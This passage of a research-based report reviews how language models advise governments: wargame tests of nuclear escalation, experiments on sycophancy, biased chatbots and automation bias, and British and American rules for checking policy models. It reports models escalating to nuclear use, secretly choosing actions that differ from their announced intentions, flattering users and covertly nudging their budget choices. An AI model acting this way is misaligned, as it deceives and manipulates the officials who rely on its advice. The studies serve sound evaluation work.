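Tests of foreign-policy advice have produced the most alarming results. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put five models in charge of invented countries for 14 simulated days. The models chose from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a conflict. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five were prone to sudden escalation, GPT-4-Base most of all. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that turns a model into a usable assistant, so its results are weak evidence of how the chatbots officials use would behave.

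*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found that newer models were no more peaceful than earlier ones. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it faced a copy of itself. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of those 14, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in 9. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

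Full nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation randomly made some actions more extreme than the player intended. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its games with a deadline but only one of its six without. The games with deadlines had different scenarios, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference.

In Payne's earlier study, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), by contrast, models chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions across three English-language scenarios, including a border dispute and a trade dispute. Those decisions were separate choices about risk, whereas the later study used long contests that one side had to win.

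League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, also suspect that the rules of the game matter. Their AI players avoided war over a border dispute, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the dispute became a nuclear war. They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether the goal or another feature of the game made the difference. They also cite Payne as finding tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but in his paper that figure is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals.

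The largest of these tests, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), resembles advising more than playing a game. It asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 responses. In a crisis, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. They chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of responses. Almost all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

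When given each crisis prompt five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the prompts. For 24%, they recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. The researchers shuffled the options each time, so some of this variation may come from the order of the options. Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often.

The country receiving the advice affected the models' recommendations more than added sentences about a threat to its survival and a possible nuclear strike. The models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of responses for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Their result seems to conflict with *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), in which models often recommended less forceful action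 for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. The two tests used different models, and the 2025 test was not limited to nuclear decisions, so both results could be right.

Fixed options can also hide advice that a model would otherwise give. In a smaller check, Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to the options. For arms control, where the original options were to cooperate or not, the models rejected both in 14 of 24 responses. All 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions, as many diplomats probably would. The main test has no answers from human experts, so nobody can tell from it whether a 10% rate of nuclear threats is high.

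The researchers do not treat any test result as approval for real use. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), a summary from the company that helped build the benchmark, recommends repeating runs and varying the wording, but adds that this would not show that a model is ready to inform national-security decisions. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) would require more before a wargame that uses language models can inform policy. The wargame's users would need a safety case that others could audit, meaning a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe for that particular purpose.

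### Where the results agree and conflict

Nearly all of these tests found that advice can change with details that a busy official might overlook. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), rewording a prompt without changing its meaning often altered the advice more than random variation between runs did. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

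The tests gave mixed results on whether models follow their users. The two replies in AlgorithmWatch's email example each suited their recipient. In the study by Pradhan and colleagues, most replies from Ministral, Qwen and GPT-5.6 Terra did too, but Grok often held to its own side, and Claude and Muse mostly declined to take a side. The claim that AI is sycophantic is therefore too broad for a ministry to rely on. The ministry needs results for its own model and for the kind of question its officials ask.

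The choice of measure can also make findings appear to conflict. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests whether a model's analysis of an international conflict shifts when the user states a different nationality. Its index averages scores of +1 for a shift towards the user's country, −1 for a shift away and 0 for no shift. A model that shifts towards the user's country half the time and away the other half scores zero, the same as a model that never shifts, even though the second model would be a much more reliable adviser.

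Results also go out of date quickly and may not apply to closely related models. When Scale AI announced the nuclear benchmark in December 2026, two of the models in it, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, already had successors. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test, found that Claude Sonnet 5.5's willingness to order a strike depended heavily on the nationality of the civilians who would be killed, but the larger Opus 5.5 did not show the same pattern. A government's instructions and documents can also change a model's behaviour, so Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system that officials will use.

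Researchers wrote the prompts for all these tests, so officials' real requests may get different answers. Most tests stop after one reply, whereas Germany's digital minister usually goes through four or five rounds with a model. A model that moves toward its user's view a little in each round could end up far from its first answer, or the minister could notice the problem and correct it. None of the tests had officials make decisions with the advice, so they cannot show how often either would happen.

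## Experiments on people who receive AI advice

A biased or careless answer from an AI adviser does little harm if the official who reads it notices the problem. Governments rely on this when they respond to concerns about AI advice by saying that a named person still makes the decision. Researchers can test this safeguard by giving some people good advice, others bad advice and others none, then comparing their decisions. Few of these experiments have involved public officials, and those that have mostly measured the quality of routine work.

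### Trials with public officials

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland. Participants chose a document task or a data task, and the researchers then gave a tool built on GPT-4o to randomly selected members of each group. In the document task, staff answered questions about insurance companies' reports. Those with AI scored 17% higher and took 33 minutes on average, compared with 50 for those without it. In the data task, staff analysed a large insurance dataset. Those with AI scored 32.3 out of 40, compared with 36.5 for those without it.

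On the document task, the AI group did well when the answer was in one section of a report but worse when a good answer needed information from throughout it, as a policy briefing often does. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones would probably do better on both tasks. The data result still matters because staff apparently did not catch the tool's mistakes, even though they could have got better answers from a spreadsheet.

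Other trials tested AI advice on individual decisions. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial in which a chatbot raised the accuracy of benefits caseworkers by 40% on average, with the largest gains in the hardest cases, but in a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, caseworkers tended to use it less over time. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports a much larger trial, which covered 1,559 judges in 118 Pakistani courts. Both tools helped people find the right rule in a large body of material. Advice on what the rule should be, such as where to set a benefit threshold, is harder to evaluate because no manual contains the correct answer.

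### Politically biased advice

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI and policy choices. The researchers asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a city's mayor and divide its remaining funds among four services. Participants wrote a first budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then submitted a final one. The chatbots used GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and the researchers had secretly instructed some of them to take a liberal or a conservative position.

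The table shows the average change between the two budgets, in percentage points of the available money, for people whose chatbot opposed their party's views.

| Service | Democrats with a conservative chatbot | Republicans with a liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

The average Democrat with $100 million to spend would have moved $5.7 million out of education after a short conversation with a chatbot. All the chatbots used similar persuasion techniques, but they framed the budget differently, with the conservative one talking more about security, for example. Someone who checked its replies for false statements might have found none and missed the bias.

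The researchers made these chatbots much more partisan than an ordinary commercial model, so the shifts do not show what a ministry should expect from an ordinary model. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) cites a later study, by Rathje and colleagues (2025), in which standard models did not change people's attitudes on four highly polarised issues, though models explicitly told to agree or disagree with the user sometimes did.

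### Advice from ordinary chatbots

Many people expect sycophantic advice to push users further towards what they already wanted. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with 1,500 people and 30 tasks, including choosing investments, forecasting share prices and supporting or opposing a public policy. Each participant did ten tasks. They said which way they were leaning and then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none before deciding. The researchers compared how far apart the two camps ended up:

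$$\text{effect} = (\bar y_{up} - \bar y_{down})_{\text{chat}} - (\bar y_{up} - \bar y_{down})_{\text{no chat}}$$

Here $\bar y_{up}$ is the average final choice of people who first leaned towards a higher number, and $\bar y_{down}$ is the average for those who leaned towards a lower one.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the two camps closer together, with an effect of −0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the opposite. Accuracy also rose by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think users learned something from the replies and allowed for the flattery. The more sycophantic chatbot brought the camps together less, but did not leave them further apart than they were with no chatbot.

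This is good evidence against the simplest fear about sycophancy, but the measure only detects changes in the gap between the camps. It would miss a chatbot that moved all its users towards a stricter benefit threshold by the same amount. Fisher and colleagues found something close to this effect when they showed that a biased chatbot could move people from both parties in the same direction.

People can also like AI advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) recruited 600 people, 150 of them as human advisers, and analysed the 572 who remained after exclusions. Participants who were not advisers talked to ChatGPT-5.5, a human adviser or nobody, then decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They rated the AI as far more trustworthy than the human advisers,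 by about 0.9 standard deviations. But donations averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, and these differences were not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of a few pounds.

When the researchers asked the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount to a participant, the average was about £37. A model's own choices in a test can therefore be a poor guide to the advice it gives users.

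Forecasts give researchers a simple way to measure how much people rely on advice. For *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants acted as city managers who made a forecast, had a chance to receive advice from an AI system or a human expert, and then submitted a final forecast. A common way to describe such a revision is

$$y_{final} = w\,y_{own} + (1-w)\,y_{advice}$$

where $w$ is the weight that people keep on their own first judgement. Suppose an official first expects 10,000 claimants to find work, the adviser says 16,000 and the official settles on 14,000. Then $w$ is one-third, so the advice counted for twice as much as the official's own judgement.

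Researchers can also vary the advice itself, as in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments in Korea. Participants chose a portfolio, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their choice. Some saw recommendations from GPT-4 Turbo and others saw more cautious ones from GPT-4o, so comparing the two groups shows how much the content of the advice changes people's choices. Some participants also saw a written rationale, which lets the researchers separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommended numbers.

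### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it leaves out. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to advice. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI switched after its advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with some background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. These differences are modest, and the rates include switches to correct answers, so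 they measure reliance on AI rather than mistakes.

The survey took place in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. In May 2025 the researchers repeated it with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. With the easier images, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, whether the advice was right or wrong, and the comparison group in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

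Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training explains the difference. That is plausible, but the training was not randomly assigned, and the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice images right, compared with 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but they may also have been more motivated. They were no better at accepting correct advice, which both groups rejected in about 45% of trials.

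Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. Participants assessed teachers using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 members of the public, participants followed negative predictions more readily when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority, which the researchers call selective adherence. They did not find this pattern in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

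*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers and found that they trusted its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations made no difference. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people were slow to change their minds after advice from an opaque algorithm, and that their response depended on whether the advice confirmed what they already thought. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more willing to change their minds, perhaps because a conversation can give reasons and facts as well as a recommendation.

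### Warnings, training and a first opinion

Telling people about a model's bias does not seem to protect them much. In Fisher and colleagues' study, about 54% of the participants who used a biased chatbot recognised its bias, and they were swayed about as much as those who did not. The study may have been too small to detect a difference, but Pradhan and colleagues cite later research which similarly found that telling users a system was sycophantic changed what they thought of it without reliably reducing its influence. This makes sense because a mayor who knows that a chatbot is conservative still does not know how much to cut from the veterans' budget to correct for its bias.

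The evidence on training is more hopeful but weak. Participants in Fisher and colleagues' study who said they knew more about AI than most people were somewhat less affected in a few of the comparisons. But the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found suggests that an introductory course could make things worse, by moving an official from the group that distrusts AI to the one that relies on it most. To find out, someone would have to give the course to randomly chosen officials and then test them with wrong advice.

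Officials could also write down their own view before they see the AI's. Most of these experiments asked every participant who received advice for a first answer, so they cannot show whether this helps. It was not enough for Fisher and colleagues' participants, who wrote a whole budget first and still changed it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea more directly in 2021, with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. They tried three ways of making people think for themselves, including having them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. Taken together, these reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people disliked the designs that worked best. Even if writing down a first view doesn't protect the writer, an investigator can compare it with the final decision.

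People may find it harder to keep checking AI advice as models improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. An official who has read 50 sound briefings from an AI adviser has less reason to check the next one, even if it contains a wrong estimate.

### Green's argument about human oversight

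Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Drawing on earlier experiments of this kind, he argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect of them. People follow bad recommendations, override good ones and get little help from explanations. A rule that requires human oversight can therefore make a faulty system look acceptable without making it safer. It also shifts blame from the agency that bought the system towards the official who failed to catch the mistake.

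Some evidence suggests that people find AI decisions more acceptable when humans are involved. In a 2020 experiment on EU budget decisions, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich found that participants regarded decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. On two of three measures, participants rated decisions by politicians and AI together about as highly as decisions by politicians alone. Their approval did not depend on evidence that the politicians could spot the AI's errors.

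Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the proposal before the agency could adopt it. Green does not want governments to remove people from decisions.

People sometimes catch errors in the advice they receive. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a software fault had produced some wrong risk scores. They reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. But the staff had other information about each family, whereas a minister advised by an AI system may have only its briefing.

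Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price add that there are reasons to involve a person besides correcting errors, such as taking responsibility and treating the people affected with dignity. These reasons strongly support leaving the benefit threshold to a minister who answers to parliament, but they give no reason to trust the employment estimate.

Green's proposal is more practical for a system with one purpose than for a general chatbot. A ministry could test whether caseworkers catch a risk score's mistakes. Testing every kind of question that policy officials ask a chatbot would take much longer, and the provider might replace the model before the ministry finished.

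The newer experiments make Green's premise look somewhat too pessimistic, since AI advice often improves decisions and most people do not simply obey it. But the experiments support his narrower point that a person's signature on a decision is poor evidence that they checked the advice. Even the cadets, who resisted wrong advice fairly well, were no better than the public at recognising when the advice was right.

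### From experiments to cabinet decisions

The AI conversations in Maier and colleagues' experiment lasted about four minutes on average, far less than Germany's digital minister often spends with chatbots in a day. A minister who uses a model repeatedly could learn where it goes wrong, or could gradually come to see different options as normal. A single-session experiment cannot show which of these happens.

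Ministers also have more at stake than a share of £97. They may check advice more carefully because a bad decision could end their careers, but they may also be keener to find support for a policy they have already promised. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, warns that experiments with online workers often miss what real decision-makers know and how their institutions work. In a cabinet, a colleague from another department might spot a bad estimate, but if the whole cabinet has read the same AI summary, having more people involved would not mean more checking.

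These designs also mostly test how people respond to advice they are given. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure errors of omission, where someone overlooks a problem because the system did not mention it. An experiment could measure such errors by leaving a good option out of a briefing and counting how many officials ask about it.

Governments have enough users to run larger trials. Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique's *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026) describes a French pilot with 10,000 licences for an AI assistant. With that many licences, a government could randomly assign who gets the assistant and compare the two groups' briefings.

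Research with policymakers themselves has only begun. *GenAI* is an experiment on Italian policymakers' preferences about using AI to summarise evidence. A trial in Sri Lanka, *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), comes closer to strategic decisions. It is due to study an AI tool for economic policymaking until January 2028. Its main outcomes are attitudes to evidence, perceptions of AI, reported use of evidence and use of the platform. They do not include which policies the officials choose.

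## How governments have checked their own policy models

A minister's signature is weak evidence that anyone checked the advice, but governments also have rules for testing and reviewing their conventional policy models. Britain's rules are unusually detailed, largely because of a mistake in a rail franchise competition.

### The West Coast rail franchise

In January 2012 the Department for Transport invited four companies to bid for a contract to run trains between London and Glasgow for more than 13 years. A company might win by promising the government large payments, then earn less than it expected and walk away. To reduce this risk, the department could require the bidder's parent company to commit a loan to the train operator, with larger loans for riskier bids.

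Officials planned to calculate the loan with a model that simulated an operator's finances under 500 economic scenarios. According to the Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012), they would increase the loan until the operator defaulted in no more than 4.4% of the scenarios, or 22 of the 500. In symbols, the required loan was

$$L^* = \min\Big\{L \ge 0 : \frac{1}{500}\sum_{s=1}^{500} d_s(L) \le 0.044\Big\}$$

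where $d_s(L)$ is 1 if an operator with loan $L$ defaults in scenario $s$, and 0 if it does not.

The model's results were in 2010 prices, but officials read them as cash amounts. With inflation of 3% a year, £100 million in 2010 prices is about £151 million in 2024, so the mistake matters a lot in a long contract. The inquiry found that the mistake understated the loans by nearly 50%. The department had also told bidders it would assume that revenue changed by 1.8% for every 1% change in national output, but the model used 1.4%. Using 1.8% in the model would have made the loans even larger.

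Analysts had originally built the model to design a scheme that adjusted operators' payments when the economy grew faster or slower than forecast. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) found that no one ran extra checks on the model when officials decided to use it for the loans. Officials also refused to show it to the bidders because they knew its assumptions were open to challenge.

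A committee of senior officials used its own judgement to set the final loans, rather than taking them straight from the model. It asked for £190 million from First Group and £40 million from Virgin, which already ran the line. Yet a paper for the minister stated that the loan was "calculated so as to leave the probability of default" at 4.4%. Testing the model could not have revealed that the paper presented the officials' judgement as a model's result.

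The department announced on 15 August that First had won. Virgin, which could afford to sue, went to court, and officials discovered the errors only while preparing to defend their decision. They cancelled the competition on 3 October. They had missed earlier warnings, including a concern that the department's outside lawyers raised within days of the committee's meeting. Virgin had also sent a consultant's critique before the award, but officials reviewed it quickly and found nothing significant in it.

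By December 2012 the department had spent an estimated £8.9 million on staff and advisers for the competition, the court case and the reviews that followed. It expected to pay the bidders another £40 million for their wasted costs, according to Rail Technology Magazine. Margaret Hodge, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, put the cost at £50 million "at the very least" in the committee's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition* (2013). The inquiry did not try to work out who would have won if the loans had been correct.

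### The Macpherson review

The government then asked Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to find out how departments checked their other models. For HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013), his team asked departments to list their business-critical models. A model counted if it drove major funding decisions, if a department's plans depended on it, or if an error could do serious financial, legal or reputational damage. Departments and their agencies identified just under 500. About a fifth simulated policy options, as the benefit ministry's model would.

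Macpherson recommended that each business-critical model have a single senior owner throughout its life. When officials sent ministers important advice based on the model, they were to summarise the checks and confirm that the owner was satisfied with them. The amount of testing would depend on the model's complexity and the damage an error could do, and might range from basic checks for a simple, low-risk model to an outside audit for a complex one behind a major decision. If there was no time for proper checks, officials had to say so.

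The recommendation on publishing a list was weaker. The official who answers to Parliament for a department's spending "may wish to confirm" that an up-to-date public list existed.

### The 2022 audit

The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) surveyed 17 departments, which reported 962 business-critical models. That was about twice the 2013 count, but the two counts are not directly comparable, given that the later one left out models owned by agencies, and that departments used at least six definitions of "business-critical".

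Only nine of the 17 departments had published their own list since the Macpherson review, and only four had updated it since January 2017. The auditors also searched for public information about 75 models from four departments and found nothing about 45 of them. They found the assumptions behind 14 and a description of the uncertainties for four, but no department had published a model itself.

Independent checking was patchy too. The auditors studied 12 cases in detail, including several at the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most British benefits. All of that department's second reviewers worked in the same team as the analysts whose models they reviewed. In another audit, the office found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models behind one department's accounts. Only members of the modelling teams had reviewed the calculations. The department corrected the figures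 before publishing its accounts.

Ministers and senior officials usually received a single best estimate, with little analysis of how wrong it might be. Some analysts said the people who commissioned models gave them too little time or money for checks. The National Audit Office could not identify any one body responsible for standards across government. The Treasury had published the Aqua Book, the government's main guide to checking analysis, but did not consider itself responsible for updating it.

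Twelve case studies cannot show how common these problems were, and some departments did better. A small team at the tax authority independently reviewed a sample of important models each year. The business department scored the quality assurance of every model and expected at least 90% for business-critical ones. Macpherson's rules therefore seem workable, but departments could neglect them for years without much consequence.

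### The 2025 edition of the Aqua Book

The new edition of the Aqua Book, which the Government Analysis Function published in June 2025, divides analytical work among four roles. A commissioner asks the question, an analyst answers it, an assurer checks the analysis, and an approver confirms that the checks were adequate. One person may hold several roles for a quick piece of work, but the analyst may never also be the assurer. This is stricter than the practice auditors found in 2022.

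The new edition also addresses the main failures in the rail case. Anyone who reuses a model should check that its method and assumptions suit the new question. Departments should publish a list of business-critical models and their purposes at least once a year. In the book, "should" means that a department must comply or explain why it has not. A department may leave a model off the list for several reasons, including that the policy is still under development, which is when outsiders could most easily influence the decision.

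Under the guidance, analysts and commissioners should first discuss whether an AI model suits the problem. Because they cannot inspect the model's workings, they should put more weight on the design of the analysis and on experts who check the results. Analysts should test a model on data they did not use to build it, and compare generative AI output with known correct answers. They should also plan regular reviews, since a model may get worse as conditions change.

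These rules are sensible for a project with a plan and a budget, but they are harder to apply when an official asks a chatbot how many claimants would find work. The answer probably counts as analysis, which the book defines as collecting, manipulating and interpreting information for use in decisions, and all analysis must have an independent assurer. But few officials are likely to find a second person to check every answer.

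There is little evidence on compliance since 2022, and the National Audit Office does not seem to have repeated its survey. In 2023 the Department for Education found an error of about £370 million in its calculation of school funding. It then published an external review, which praised the team for taking responsibility. The National Audit Office's *Audit insights* (2026) reports £21.2 billion of corrections to the value of assets and liabilities during its 2024–25 audits, but does not show how much of this came from faulty models. Financial auditors also check figures that end up in accounts, and a forecast that leads a minister to change a benefit threshold may never appear there.

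### Independent challenge in American banks

Banks use models to estimate how much they can safely lend and how much they might lose. American supervisors issued SR 11-7, guidance on the risks of these models, in April 2011. They replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

Both versions of the guidance call for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who did not build the model. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, expects these people to have relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get the model changed. British rules concentrate on expertise and independence. The specialists who opposed the contiguous cull in 2001 did not have enough influence. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, a bank that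 buys a model from a supplier that keeps its code secret should still learn as much as it can about how the model works and compare its predictions with what happens.

The best-known failure under the old guidance came within a year, in January 2012, when JPMorgan Chase's own model reviewers approved a new way of measuring the risk on a large set of trades despite too little testing. The traders wanted the new method because they were exceeding their risk limits under the old one. The new method roughly halved the measured risk, partly because a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The bank lost about $6 billion on the trades. An independent review team is therefore not enough if the people who want a particular answer can rush the reviewers.

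The 2026 version is also weaker in some respects. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance leaves out simple spreadsheet arithmetic, so it would not have covered the averages behind Reinhart and Rogoff's debt threshold. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must still manage the risks of these tools under their general rules. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use them. For now, the most developed rules on independent challenge do not apply to the kind of system a ministry would use as an adviser.

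### Scoring past forecasts

Fiscal councils are official bodies that forecast or assess public finances independently of the ministers who set budgets. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the government's official economic and budget forecasts since 2010. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) does similar work for the US Congress. Both compare their past forecasts with what happened and publish the results.

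In June 2010 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecast that the British economy would grow by 2.8% in 2012. The first official estimates showed almost no growth, but statisticians later revised the figure to about 1.5%. This revision cut the forecast's error from nearly three percentage points to about 1.3. Anyone who scores a forecast has to decide how long to wait for reliable data.

One of the CBO's errors is closer to the benefit example because it concerns how people respond to a policy. In March 2010 the CBO estimated that 21 million people would get health insurance through the new Obamacare marketplaces in 2016. About half that many did, partly because fewer employers than expected stopped offering insurance. In 2017 the CBO published a comparison of its projections with the results.

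One large error says little about a forecaster's general accuracy. Two common measures use all its forecasts:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - a_i) \qquad\qquad \text{average error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |f_i - a_i|$$

where $f_i$ is a forecast, $a_i$ is the actual result and $n$ is the number of forecasts. Suppose the benefit ministry forecast that 16,000, 9,000 and 5,000 people would find work after three reforms, and the actual numbers were 10,000, 12,000 and 8,000. Its bias is zero because the errors cancel out, but its average error is 4,000. A minister needs both numbers, since a consistently optimistic adviser is easier to correct than an erratic one.

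Forecasts can be scored against later results without access to the model that produced them. The OBR does not routinely see the departmental models whose outputs it uses, but its reports compare some of their forecasts with later results. It can also change a department's forecast before using it. But scoring comes too late to correct the decision that the forecast informed, and it cannot show whether the minister was considering the right options.

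### Sensitivity auditing

A model can be accurate and still answer the wrong question. The Aqua Book encourages analysts to discuss the problem with the person who commissioned the work, but that person then signs off the specification. Andrea Saltelli and three colleagues proposed a wider review in 2013, which they called sensitivity auditing. It has seven rules, given here in plainer words:

- Check whether people are using the model to investigate a question or to win an argument.
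- Look for assumptions that the modellers did not state.
- Check whether they understated the uncertainty in their inputs to make the result look precise.
- Find the assumptions that most affect the result before critics find them.
- Make the model and its data open to outsiders.
- "Do the right sums" by checking that the model addresses the right problem.
- Vary all the uncertain assumptions together and see how far the result moves.

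The fourth and seventh rules are mostly sensitivity analysis. The others deal with how people framed the question and what they did with the answer. In the benefit example, an auditor would ask why the ministry calculated how many people would find work but not how many would fall into debt.

In 2017 Luisa Araujo, Saltelli and Sylke Schnepf examined PISA, the international school tests run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in this way. Governments use the results to justify education reforms. By one estimate, raising every EU country's score by 25 points would eventually add about €35 trillion to the EU's output. The three researchers raised two problems that a check of the arithmetic would not have found. They questioned whether test scores cause growth in the way such estimates assume, and they pointed out that weaker pupils in England had been less likely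 to take part in some rounds, which raised the national average.

This case also shows the method's limits. The researchers could not make the OECD respond, and governments still use the tests. Applying the rules takes judgement, so two auditors could reach different conclusions, and an auditor who dislikes a policy can always find another unstated assumption. The European Commission's guidance on impact assessment recommends sensitivity auditing where people seriously disagree about the nature of a problem. That seems a better use of the method than routinely checking every model.

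### Which checks work for a language model

A ministry can name an owner for advice from a language model, but the owner should be responsible for a decision rather than for the software, because the manager of a chatbot with thousands of users cannot know what each of them asks. Under a rule in the Macpherson review, a policy team that borrows someone else's model must make sure that it suits the new purpose. An official who puts a chatbot's employment estimate into a briefing would likewise have to make sure that the chatbot suits that purpose.

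Record-keeping may be easier with chatbots than it was with older models. Auditors in 2022 found gaps in documents that analysts had to write by hand, whereas a chatbot can save every question and answer automatically. The log will include any assumptions the official typed in, but not those that came from the model's training text.

A second economist can also challenge the advice independently without seeing inside the model, by checking the cited studies, rewording the question and making a separate estimate with a conventional model. But a proper check might take several days, while a chatbot can write an options paper in a minute. Officials who already gave analysts too little time for checks may be even less patient with a reviewer who takes far longer than the adviser did.

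A ministry could score a language model's forecasts as fiscal councils score their own, but the provider may withdraw the model before a reform's results arrive. The ministry could instead test the replacement model on past reforms. That model might do well only because its training text described the results, so a fair test needs reforms whose results were published after its training ended.

In the rail case, accountants followed the figures through the model line by line and found where nobody had converted 2010 prices back into cash. Reviewers cannot check a language model this way because it has no such lines to follow, except in any program it writes.

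Conventional checks also depend on officials using the same version of a model that the assurer tested. A ministry can ensure this by keeping its own copy of a downloadable model, but it cannot do so with a commercial service.

Lists of models are the least useful existing check because they have the same weakness as Canada's AI register. The rail department's mistake was to use a model for a second purpose without testing it again, and officials use a chatbot for a new purpose almost every time they ask it a question.

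## Proposals for auditing AI advice on strategy

Campaigners, academics and research institutes have proposed audits designed for AI advice rather than for conventional models, but governments have tried very few of these proposals. An auditor could inspect the record of what officials asked, the AI system itself or the rules of the institution that uses it.

### Records of questions and answers

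The simplest proposal is to log every question an official asks an AI system and every answer it gives. AlgorithmWatch points out that British guidance tells officials to review AI output but assumes that the reviewer can tell which parts came from the AI. A log solves that problem if it includes the official's instructions, any attached documents, the model version and the date. The instructions matter because some guidance advises officials to add context, such as the name of the minister they are briefing, or to ask for a concise answer. Naming the minister can encourage sycophancy, and some research suggests that asking for brevity makes answers less accurate. An auditor could find both kinds of instruction in the log, but the log would not include conversations on officials' personal phones.

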